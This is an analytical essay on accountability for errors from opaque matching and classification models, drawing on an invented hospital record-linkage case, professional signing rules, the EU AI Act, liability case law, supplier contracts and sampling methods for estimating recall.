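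The company with the most control over a model may accept the least responsibility for its errors. Large providers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts that let them change or withdraw a service and that disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it. Nissenbaum complained in 1996 that software companies claimed the rights of owners but denied responsibility for defects. Those companies gave up some control over their software when they sold it on a disk, but the provider of an online model keeps that control.

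*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The table applies this to the linkage case.

| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Possible prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Built the model that scored the pair at 0.97 | Knew the training data but perhaps not the use | The model | Test it on people who share a name and birth date |
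| Linkage unit | Set the threshold and delivered the file | Knew which links were doubtful | The threshold | Mark the unchecked links in the file |
| Manager | Cut the check | Knew that clerks would miss more errors | The budget | Pay for 90 more hours |
| Analyst | Published the rate | Saw codes without names | Publication | Query a rate based on two patients |

The manager does badly in every column, and the analyst much less badly. But the facts would be harder to obtain in a real case than in this invented one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* acknowledges that suppliers may keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when different companies' products work together. For example, a threshold of 0.90 might be good enough for national totals but too low for small hospitals. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says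 the documentation of relationships between such companies is still underdeveloped.

Developers may also expect someone later in the process to catch their mistakes. Five of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees thought that a possibly biased model could still be safe because a person would make the final judgement. Two of them saw no need to build tools to help that person. One of these two, from a healthcare diagnostics start-up, considered the model's blind spots low-risk. The worst result, in this person's view, was a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60, though Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might disagree.

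The study had only 17 interviewees, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common this attitude is. But the attitude could plausibly have affected the linkage case. The supplier relies on the unit to check the links, the unit relies on the analyst to notice strange rates, and the analyst assumes that the unit has delivered a clean file. Each has a reason to think that somebody else is doing the important check, and even people who do check a model's work miss many errors.

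### Moral crumple zones

If everyone relies on a later check, the last person in the chain may get the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure in a system she had little control over.

Elish gives the example of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a vital tank, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to test valves in a way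 that saved time and money.

The analyst is the most likely crumple zone in the linkage case. Her name is on the publication, so the hospital will probably call her first, and the publication doesn't mention that the manager cut the number of checks. A clerk could have been in the same position if the manager had kept all 6,000 checks but allowed only ten hours for them. The clerk would have had six seconds for each link, and her signature would have been on the file.

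Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent. The operators did shut off the pumps, and the analyst did publish a surprising rate without asking about it. Judging whether the analyst took too much of the blame requires knowing how much she deserved, and the idea of a crumple zone does not establish that. Careless staff could even use the idea as an excuse.

Elish's idea of the crumple zone may fit data work less well than it fits crashes. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. She contrasts Three Mile Island with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one. By then, investigators had assigned fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Errors in linked data often come to light slowly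 too, if they do at all, so the greater danger may be that nobody is held responsible for them.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard 2020) argues that AI has not created a responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Many of Matthias's critics agree with him that the gap exists. Pessimists want to restrict AI because of it, and optimists want to bridge it. People respond to harm by demanding answers and improvements as well as by assigning blame. The linkage unit can still separate the two records, warn the analyst and bring back the full check.

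A flexible practice can also change for the worse, for instance if people stop expecting answers from anyone who uses a computer. And the hospital cannot learn from a promise to do better whether anyone wronged it.

At the other extreme, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability is impossible in groups of people and AI agents that meet certain formal conditions. Before applying the proof to a linkage project, somebody would have to show that the project meets those conditions. If it did, the institution could reorganise the work in response.

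Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver treated the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best. According to Kiener, a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

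On this view, the supplier, the linkage unit, the manager and the analyst all owe the hospital an answer. Kiener denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it, so the analyst cannot excuse herself by pointing to the other three. A larger contribution can strengthen the duty to answer, and the hospital could reasonably ask the unit first.

Kiener's argument about who should answer for an error is convincing, but it does not settle who deserves blame. Kiener could be right that four parties must answer for a false link that got past every reasonable check, even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for it.

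It is less clear what their answers should contain. Kiener says that an answer need not be a detailed report of what happened, and the child's parents might mainly want to know that the driver took care. But the hospital wants to know why the unit joined the two records and whether it has made the same mistake with others, and four sincere apologies would not answer those questions. Even if the model is too opaque for the unit to explain the score of 0.97, the unit can say which details matched. It can also say why it set the threshold at 0.90 and why no clerk looked at the link, because people made those decisions.

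### Delegating to a junior, a contractor and a model

Long before machine learning, employers had to decide how much responsibility to hand over with the work they delegated. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) states that accountability requires identifiable people or organisations who can be questioned and may face consequences. The table compares three ways the unit could have delegated the linking.

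| Can the unit... | Trained junior | Contractor | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question them? | Yes, and a colleague can check the reasons against the records | As far as the contract allows | It can ask for an explanation, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer |
| Correct them? | Yes, often by explaining a mistake once | Yes, by rejecting the work | Yes, by changing the threshold, adding a rule or having the model retrained, which may cause new errors |
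| Train them? | Yes, through practice and feedback | Usually the contractor's job | Only if the supplier allows it, and usually with many examples |
| Sanction them? | Yes, with a warning or dismissal | Yes, by withholding payment or ending the contract | No |

If a supervisor trains a junior clerk well and samples her work, and the clerk then guesses at a link because she wants to go home, the clerk deserves most of the blame. She knew better and could have acted differently. A model cannot take blame in this way. As the handbook chapter argues, holding someone morally responsible makes sense only if other people's reactions can affect them, which is not true of today's machines. Switching the model off may protect patients, but it does not punish anyone. The blame a junior would have taken therefore either stays with the people who delegated the work or disappears.

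*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that a gap in responsibility is sometimes welcome, because some choices are a heavy burden for whoever has to make them. Choosing a linkage threshold is a mild example. A low threshold creates false readmissions and a high one hides real ones, so somebody may suffer either way. But the unit, not the model, chose the threshold of 0.90, and if nobody had to answer for that choice, nobody would have much reason to reconsider it when a small hospital complained.

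Human judgement is opaque too, so opacity is not the main difference between the junior and the model. Matthias observes that people test each other instead. The unit can also test a model. But a clerk works slowly enough for a supervisor to notice a bad habit, whereas a model can repeat the same mistake across 600,000 links in one run. Correcting a model is also less predictable. A pet-care start-up in Hopkins and Booth's study found that performance could drop unexpectedly when it retrained its model with more videos of dogs.

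The comparison with the contractor supports a more relaxed attitude to opacity. A hospital that sends blood samples to an outside laboratory agrees a standard, checks some of the results and can switch to another laboratory, but it does not watch the technicians. By the same reasoning, the linkage unit may use a model that it cannot inspect if it has its own tests and some remedy if the model fails them. Some clients, though, also expect people to explain their work. The head of analytics who had given up on proprietary models had also let an engineering team go because it would not do so.

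Online models often come without these safeguards. Under the contract terms that Cobbe and colleagues describe, the provider accepts no liability and can change the model at any time. The linkage unit would probably turn down a human contractor who offered similar terms. If it accepts them from a software company because the model is cheap, it has chosen to take the risk, and the hospital is entitled to ask why.

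## What professional rules and the law require

Many professions decide in advance who is accountable for a piece of work by having someone sign it. Systematic reviewers, lawyers and auditors have kept this rule while adopting machine-learning tools. Under it, the analyst who published the small hospital's readmission rate would be accountable for it, whatever the supplier, the linkage unit and the manager had done.

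### Review authors

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out a joint policy for four organisations that publish systematic reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI but remain accountable for the review's content, methods and findings, including the decision to use AI and its effects.

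Authors must also justify that decision by showing that the tool is methodologically sound, will not undermine the review's conclusions and suits this particular review. For example, good results on drug trials would help justify using a tool for another review of drug trials, but not for a review of reading programmes in schools. If the published tests leave doubts, authors may need to try the tool on some of the review's own studies first. Flemyng and colleagues acknowledge that this takes time and skill, and that authors must decide whether the tool is worth it.

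The finished review should give the tool's name, version and date of use, the stages it affected, the evidence that it works, its limitations and any interest the authors have in it. Where practical, authors should also publish their prompts, data and code. These duties cover AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study is eligible, but generally not AI that corrects spelling.

If a tool for removing duplicate search results wrongly merges the records of two different trials, the review loses one of them, just as it would if a screener had rejected it. The policy's examples of a judgement do not include removing duplicates, however.

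The policy also describes how AI might improve a review by acting as a second reader. A single person screening abstracts wrongly excludes an estimated 13 per cent of relevant studies. Suppose an AI tool misses 10 per cent of them, and the review keeps any study that either reader accepts. If their mistakes were independent, the review would lose only 1.3 per cent of relevant studies (0.13 × 0.10). The real gain would probably be smaller, since people and models often make mistakes on the same texts.

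### Lawyers

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may have millions of emails, so its lawyers often use a classifier to find the relevant ones. One of the lawyers then signs the company's response to the demand.

By signing, the lawyer certifies that the response is legally justified, has no improper purpose and is reasonable in the circumstances. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry", as the court explained in *Taylor v. Trigeno*. Her signature also means she has made a reasonable effort to ensure the client handed over everything responsive to the demand, according to the official note quoted in Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*. If a certification violates these requirements without substantial justification, the court must penalise the lawyer, the client or both under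 *Rule 26* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

The lawyer is therefore responsible for her effort, not for a perfect result. Suppose the classifier finds 80 per cent of the relevant emails but misses one that would have decided the case. A lawyer who tested it on a sample and investigated anything odd has probably done her duty. A lawyer who signed without any test may not have, even if the classifier missed nothing important.

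Lawyers must also supervise the people and tools they use. *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026), an overview by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, summarises the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI. Under that opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's benefits and risks, or help from someone who has one, and must check the tool's output to an appropriate degree. Managers must set a policy for using such tools, and supervising lawyers must make sure staff are trained to use them properly.

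Courts have generally wanted parties to disclose that they are using a classifier, and often to name the software and explain how they will test the results. They have been less willing to make a party reveal the documents it used to train the classifier. In a 2013 case about hip implants, the judge would not order the manufacturer to disclose its training documents but urged it to reconsider its refusal. It is still unclear whether the other side can demand to see the prompts when a party uses an LLM.

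Tests by Teofili and colleagues showed that an LLM's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Quinn Emanuel is therefore too optimistic in saying that an LLM's stated reasons allow a reviewer to identify precisely why it misjudged a document. Those reasons may still help a lawyer spot an ambiguous instruction, but she should reword the prompt and run it again before concluding that she has found the cause.

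### Auditors

Auditors check companies' accounts and sign an opinion on them. Their UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), says that AI does not change who is accountable. "You can't blame it on the box," its executive director of regulatory standards said, as quoted in Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*. The audit partners remain accountable, not the developers.

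The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes four ways to gain confidence in a tool: designing it well, testing it before use, training staff and having people review the results. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, the firm may review its output less extensively. A firm approves a tool for a particular use, so one that summarises board minutes well would need a separate assessment before the firm used it to examine contracts.

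The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of why an auditor might need an explanation. A tool flags some entries in a retailer's accounts because their values are unusual for entries with that description, posted at that time of day. The auditors find that the values are correct. They then realise that the unusual entries might be the others with the same description, which the tool had treated as normal. They investigate and find that the transactions are genuine but the descriptions are wrong. If the tool had only labelled the first entries "high risk", the auditors might have cleared them without investigating the others.

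The FRC accepts approximate explanations of how the inputs affected the output, such as those from perturbation methods like LIME, so the explanation does not have to follow the model's internal calculations.

### What the signer can find out

These rules assign responsibility to the signer, but they give her little power to get information about the tool.

| Signer | What she answers for | What her profession does about access |
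|---|---|---|
| Review author | The review's methods and findings | Asks developers to publish how their tools work, how they tested them and where they fail |
| US lawyer | A reasonable inquiry and proper supervision | Tells her to vet the tool and its supplier |
| UK auditor | The quality of the audit | Accepts that suppliers may withhold information and suggests more testing |

None of these professional bodies regulates software suppliers. Flemyng and colleagues can refuse to publish a review that relies on an undocumented tool, which may put some pressure on developers who want researchers as customers. But a company that sells a general-purpose LLM to millions of people has little reason to respond to that pressure.

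The FRC acknowledges that an audit firm usually cannot obtain an LLM's training data and may be unable to learn the internal logic of other components it buys. The firm may still use them, but the missing information may affect how much testing it should do. The FRC expects the firm to record which versions of a tool the supplier supports, and how and when the supplier will update it. If the tool changes continuously without version numbers, the firm must record how it makes sure that the tool is still suitable.

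This is a sensible compromise for a professional who can test a tool and reject it. One of the largest accounting firms can do both. A review author with a small grant may be able to test a tool only briefly, and a junior lawyer may have to use whatever software the client has already paid for. Whether it is fair to hold the signer responsible depends more on whether she can test and reject the tool than on whether she can see inside the model.

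Even the largest firms may not look for evidence they could collect themselves. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how audit firms approve automated tools. It found that the six firms it covered did not formally monitor the tools' effect on audit quality, as Scottish Financial News reported, and mostly tracked usage for licensing. The review came out before the 2026 guidance, so practice may have improved. But partners at those firms were already accountable for their audits, and this had not led the firms to measure how the tools affected audit quality.

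### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act could give professionals some information that their own rules cannot. It distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though this awareness does not guarantee that they will catch more errors.

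Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 13 entitles it to information about the system's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A linkage unit with that information could have asked how the model performed on people who share a name and birth date.

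These duties do not apply yet. Most of them were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products that already have EU safety rules must comply from 2 August 2028.

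The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The 2026 amendment also weakened a duty that applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Now they must take measures to help staff develop it. For an EU library that uses a classifier to assign headings, this may be one of the few duties in the Act that directly affect its cataloguers.

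### Why sorting and matching may be exempt

The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes most of the work that cataloguers, statistical coders and systematic reviewers do. The list covers areas such as hiring, creditworthiness, public benefits and policing. It also covers tools that help courts research and interpret facts and law, but apparently not tools that a company's own lawyers use to find documents.

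Even a system used for something on the list can escape the high-risk duties under Article 6(3), if it poses no significant risk of harm. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing human assessment.
- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

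Recital 53, which explains the exemption, gives three examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and detecting duplicates among many applications. Its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing and linking data to other sources. Much of the work in a classification or linkage pipeline fits one of these descriptions.

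The exemption has limits, though. The following table applies them to an invented benefits office in the EU.

| Tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts incoming letters into fixed categories | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Finds possible duplicate applications for an official to compare | Exempt | The recital gives this kind of task as an example |
| Finds duplicates and closes the second application | High-risk | It decides what happens to a claim |
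| Predicts which claimants have moved abroad | High-risk | It profiles people by evaluating their movements |

The last tool could not use the exemption even if an official checked every prediction, because the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk. In general, adding a human reviewer does not help a provider avoid the duties, because in the Commission's view human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Human involvement may still help to show that the system was only meant to do a procedural or preparatory task.

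A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into harmless-looking steps. According to Cuatrecasas, the exemption does not apply to a part of a larger AI system if the parts' combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The law firm Freshfields adds that only genuinely separable parts that do not contribute to the high-risk purpose can stay outside the rules. A blocking step in a linkage pipeline would probably fail this test because it determines which records the model compares.

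The provider assesses its own system first, which is a weakness. It must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see its reasoning. The European Commission's guidelines are also not binding and were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

The argument for the exemption is that a small office should not need a full compliance programme to sort its post, especially if the software replaces error-prone sorting by hand. But a procedural task can do serious harm. If a classifier files an appeal under "general enquiries", the official who decides appeals may never see it, however carefully they decide the ones they receive. The exemption works best when somebody would notice a sorting mistake before a deadline passed.

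Under Article 25, an institution can also take on the provider's duties by accident if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If the benefits office bought an LLM that the supplier markets only for sorting letters, and then used it to decide claims, the office would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to document a model it may know very little about.

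The Act also covers only AI systems, which infer from the data they receive how to produce their outputs. The European Commission notes that not all automated decision-making meets this definition. If the British travel-data scheme had operated in the EU using only fixed matching rules, the Act would not have applied, even though the families would still have lost their child benefit.

### When a false match leads to damages

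Compensation depends more on the kind of loss somebody suffered than on the technology. In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report showed that his name matched one on a US government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people businesses may not deal with.

The credit agency TransUnion used another company's software to compare only first and last names. The method involved no machine learning, and anyone could have understood it and predicted that it would confuse people with common names.

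Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such an alert. US law requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, and the jury found that TransUnion had not. It awarded more than $60 million, which an appeal court reduced to about $40 million. TransUnion was liable even though the software came from another company.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of these people could not claim damages in federal court for the inaccurate alerts. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses during the period in question. The other 6,332 had an alert in their files, but nobody had shown that it reached a business. The majority compared this to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer.

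The comparison is reasonable if the letter stays in the drawer, but credit files exist for businesses to consult, and the people in them cannot control when that happens. The ruling also gives institutions less financial reason to look for false matches before they hurt anyone, when they are cheapest to fix.

In the invented linkage case, the second Ann Carter would have little chance of compensation under this reasoning, even though the unit added her pneumonia to someone else's history. The published rate did not name her, and the false link caused her no obvious loss. The error harmed the hospital and its waiting patients, but they would need another legal basis for a claim.

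### When the supplier counts as a decision-maker

In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a version of suppliers' common argument that they only provide a score and the customer makes the decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and would not tell her how it had weighted the information.

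EU data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it made no such decision, because the bank did. The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, because the bank had refused her loan, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

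The same division of knowledge makes responsibility hard to assign in other supply chains, and the court sensibly gave the duty to the company with the information. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company might give a counterfactual explanation, showing how different personal data would have changed the result.

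It is less clear whether *SCHUFA* would cover a company that supplies match scores. A credit score predicts how a person will behave, whereas a match score estimates whether two records belong to one person. If a benefits office stopped payments whenever a match score exceeded 0.90, the effect on a claimant could be just as serious, and the office might be just as unable to explain the score. A court might well extend the reasoning to such a case, but doing so would be harder if trained officials investigated each match and often rejected it.

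The US case *Mobley v. Workday* concerns a software supplier's responsibility for discrimination. Many employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He argues that the software discriminated against him.

Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to its software. She contrasted this with selling a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants but which does not take part in the decision. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling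 decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

The agency argument could matter for data work if a supplier's model removes people from consideration before any official sees them. It is much weaker for a tool that suggests subject headings. It also relies on US employment laws that extend liability to an employer's agents, and other laws may not.

### Product liability and its gaps

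The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation from software companies. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product even if the customer uses it online. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

That would still be hard to prove for an opaque model, so the directive helps the claimant. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. Opacity may therefore become a bigger problem for the manufacturer than for the claimant.

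Manufacturers can also be liable for defects they introduce in later updates. A customer that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. An institution should consider this risk before retraining a supplier's model on its own records.

However, the directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only people can claim, not organisations.

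| Loss caused by defective software | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient has an allergic reaction because linkage software merged her record with another woman's | Yes, as personal injury |
| A duplicate finder permanently deletes somebody's private family photographs | Yes, as destruction of data, if the person suffers a financial loss |
| The same tool deletes part of a library's catalogue | No, because the library is an organisation and uses the data professionally |
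| A family loses benefit payments after a false match | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A hospital loses income after a wrong readmission rate | No, because the hospital is an organisation and the loss is purely financial |
| A job applicant suffers discrimination | No, unless it also causes a kind of damage that the directive covers |

Most errors in sorting and matching records cause losses that the directive does not cover. They produce a wrong total, a missing article, a delayed payment or an unfair refusal. People may have claims under other laws, such as negligence, data protection or discrimination law, but these usually require them to prove more. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people bring fault-based claims about AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

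There is a reasonable case for the exclusions. A single wrong figure in official statistics can affect thousands of businesses, and a manufacturer that had to compensate them all, even when it was not at fault, might not sell the software. This argument is much weaker for the family that lost its benefit, because its loss is small and easy to calculate and foresee.

### How contracts return the risk to the buyer

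If an institution has to compensate somebody, its contract with the software supplier often prevents it from recovering the money. Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, make the customer responsible for checking it, and exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost income. They also commonly cap the supplier's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

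Suppose the linkage unit pays its supplier £40,000 a year under a contract with such a cap. The small hospital loses £300,000 while its operations are suspended and, despite the legal obstacles, wins a claim for that amount against the unit. The unit could recover at most £40,000 from the supplier, and perhaps nothing if the contract also excludes indirect losses. It would have to pay at least £260,000 itself. The 90 hours of checking that the manager had cut would have cost £2,700 at £30 an hour.

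Some contracts go further and require the customer to compensate the supplier if a third party sues the supplier over the customer's use of the software. The unit could then have to pay for a claim that the hospital brought against the supplier.

The law limits such terms. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions in standard terms must be reasonable. Commercial customers can still agree to many unfavourable terms within these limits.

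Suppliers can fairly argue for some protection from liability. The supplier in the linkage case did not choose the threshold of 0.90 or decide to publish rates for hospitals with only 20 operations. If it were liable for every consequence, it would charge far more or refuse to sell to hospitals. But capping its liability at one year's fees gives it little financial reason to test its model on rare cases such as the two Ann Carters.

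A better contract would match each party's liability more closely to what it controls. The unit could accept the risk of the threshold it sets, while the supplier accepted a higher cap on its liability for errors caused by unannounced updates. The unit could also ask for advance notice of updates, access to the old version for a few months, permission to publish its own test results and help in explaining disputed links. A small library alone is unlikely to get such terms from a large software company, but a group of libraries buying together might.

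## Testing an opaque pipeline by sampling its output

An institution can test a pipeline without knowing how the model works. People judge random samples of the results, and the institution calculates how often the pipeline was right.

Without such a test, people can badly misjudge how much they have found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20 per cent.

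Computer scientists Maura Grossman, who is also a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack study the software lawyers use to find relevant documents. Their test for this software also works for other kinds of sorting.

### Drawing the samples

The test has four steps:

1. Write down what counts as relevant before anyone sees the results.
2. Draw a random sample from every pile, including the documents that the software left out.
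3. Shuffle the samples together and give them to an expert who does not know which pile each document came from or what anyone decided about it.
4. Scale up the results for each sample to the size of its pile.

The samples must be random because convenient samples can give misleading results. The German National Library, for example, could compare its system's categories with the ones librarians chose only for works that also existed in print. The expert must also judge each document without knowing whether it was rejected, because people expect a document to be irrelevant if they know it was.

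Suppose a company's software selects 20,000 of its 100,000 documents. The expert judges 400 of the selected documents and finds 320 relevant, so precision is 80 per cent and the selected pile contains about 16,000 relevant documents. The expert also judges 1,500 of the 80,000 rejected documents and finds 15 relevant. Elusion, the share of rejected documents that are relevant, is therefore 1 per cent, which means the software missed about 800 relevant documents.

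recall = 16,000 / (16,000 + 800) ≈ 95%

Another sample of 1,500 might have contained 10 relevant documents or 20. An exact binomial calculation, which works well for small counts, gives a 95 per cent interval for elusion of about 0.56 to 1.64 per cent.

| Elusion | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56% (lower limit) | about 450 | 97% |
| 1.00% (estimate) | 800 | 95% |
| 1.64% (upper limit) | about 1,310 | 92% |

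This range accounts only for uncertainty about elusion. Precision, estimated from the sample of 400, is also uncertain and could be from about 76 to 84 per cent. In this example that hardly matters, because recall stays at about 95 per cent at either end.

A blind test of a real search would rarely give such a high figure, because experts disagree about what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, each accepts at most about 70 per cent of what the other accepts, so even an excellent search may score only about 70 per cent when an independent expert judges it. They regard an estimate of 70 to 80 per cent as consistent with a good search but not proof of one.

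An institution can deal with this problem by having two teams judge the same sample. It treats the first team's answers as correct and scores the pipeline and the second team against them. If the pipeline does at least as well as the second team, it is probably about as good as careful human work. Grossman and Cormack proposed this in 2020 but said that nobody had yet used it to check a finished search.

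### How low elusion can hide poor recall

Recall can vary widely even when elusion is only 1 per cent. Suppose relevant documents are much rarer, and the software selects only 1,000 of the 100,000. At 80 per cent precision, it has found 800 relevant documents. If elusion in the remaining 99,000 is again 1 per cent, it has missed 990, and its recall is only 45 per cent.

Elusion can be low even when the software finds no relevant documents. If 1 per cent of a collection is relevant and the software selects nothing, elusion is 1 per cent and recall is zero.

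The estimate of recall is also less certain when relevant documents are rare. If the expert again finds 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, the interval for elusion is the same, but recall could be anywhere from 33 to 59 per cent.

Lawyers often ask for a sample of about 2,400 documents because a standard calculator gives that size for a margin of error of two percentage points. Grossman and Cormack call this reasoning specious. In a set of 99,000 documents, that margin is 1,980 documents, twice the number the software missed in the example. The real margin is smaller when elusion is low, but nobody can calculate it until the expert has judged the sample.

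Finding no relevant documents in a sample of rejected ones does not prove that the software missed none. If an expert judges 1,600 rejected documents and none is relevant, elusion (the share of rejected documents that are relevant) could still be as high as 0.23 per cent. Among 4 million rejected documents, that would be 9,200 relevant ones. If the software had found 5,000 relevant documents, its recall could be as low as 35 per cent.

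### Counting the reviewers' mistakes as well

In many lawsuits, software ranks the documents and shows reviewers the ones most likely to be relevant, and the reviewers make the final decisions. The software learns from their answers, updates the ranking and continues until it finds few more relevant documents. This leaves three piles: the documents that reviewers accepted, the ones they rejected and the ones they never saw.

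The usual elusion test samples only the documents that nobody saw, so it relies on the reviewers having been right about all the others. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article by an adviser to plaintiffs' lawyers, gives a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Number sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
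| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant in the pile | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test counts all 250,000 accepted documents as relevant and adds only the 80,000 relevant documents that nobody reviewed, which gives a recall of 76 per cent (250,000/330,000). Sampling all three piles gives 37 per cent (225,000/605,000). The example is extreme, since the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 documents, but both kinds of reviewer error make the elusion test overstate recall.

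O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), including Grossman and Cormack, compared two document-search tools in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*. They used 169,000 of the more than 300 million documents from a real lawsuit about the failure of an Irish insurance company. Ten barristers searched for documents on ten topics, once with Grossman and Cormack's own tool and once with a leading commercial one. The barristers stopped when fewer than 5 per cent of the documents in three consecutive batches of 200 were relevant.

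The researchers then estimated the commercial tool's recall in three ways. The original reviewers did an elusion test, an independent reviewer judged the same elusion sample, and an independent reviewer did a blind test with samples from all the piles. The case settled before the researchers could finish, so they have all three estimates for only six topics.

| Topic | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent reviewer | Blind test of all piles |
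|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reserves | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| Claims handling | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| Underwriting and pricing | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| Audit work | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| Dealings with a separate company | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| Loans and guarantees | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The original reviewers' elusion test gave a recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind test for five of the six topics, and 14 points lower for the sixth, underwriting and pricing.

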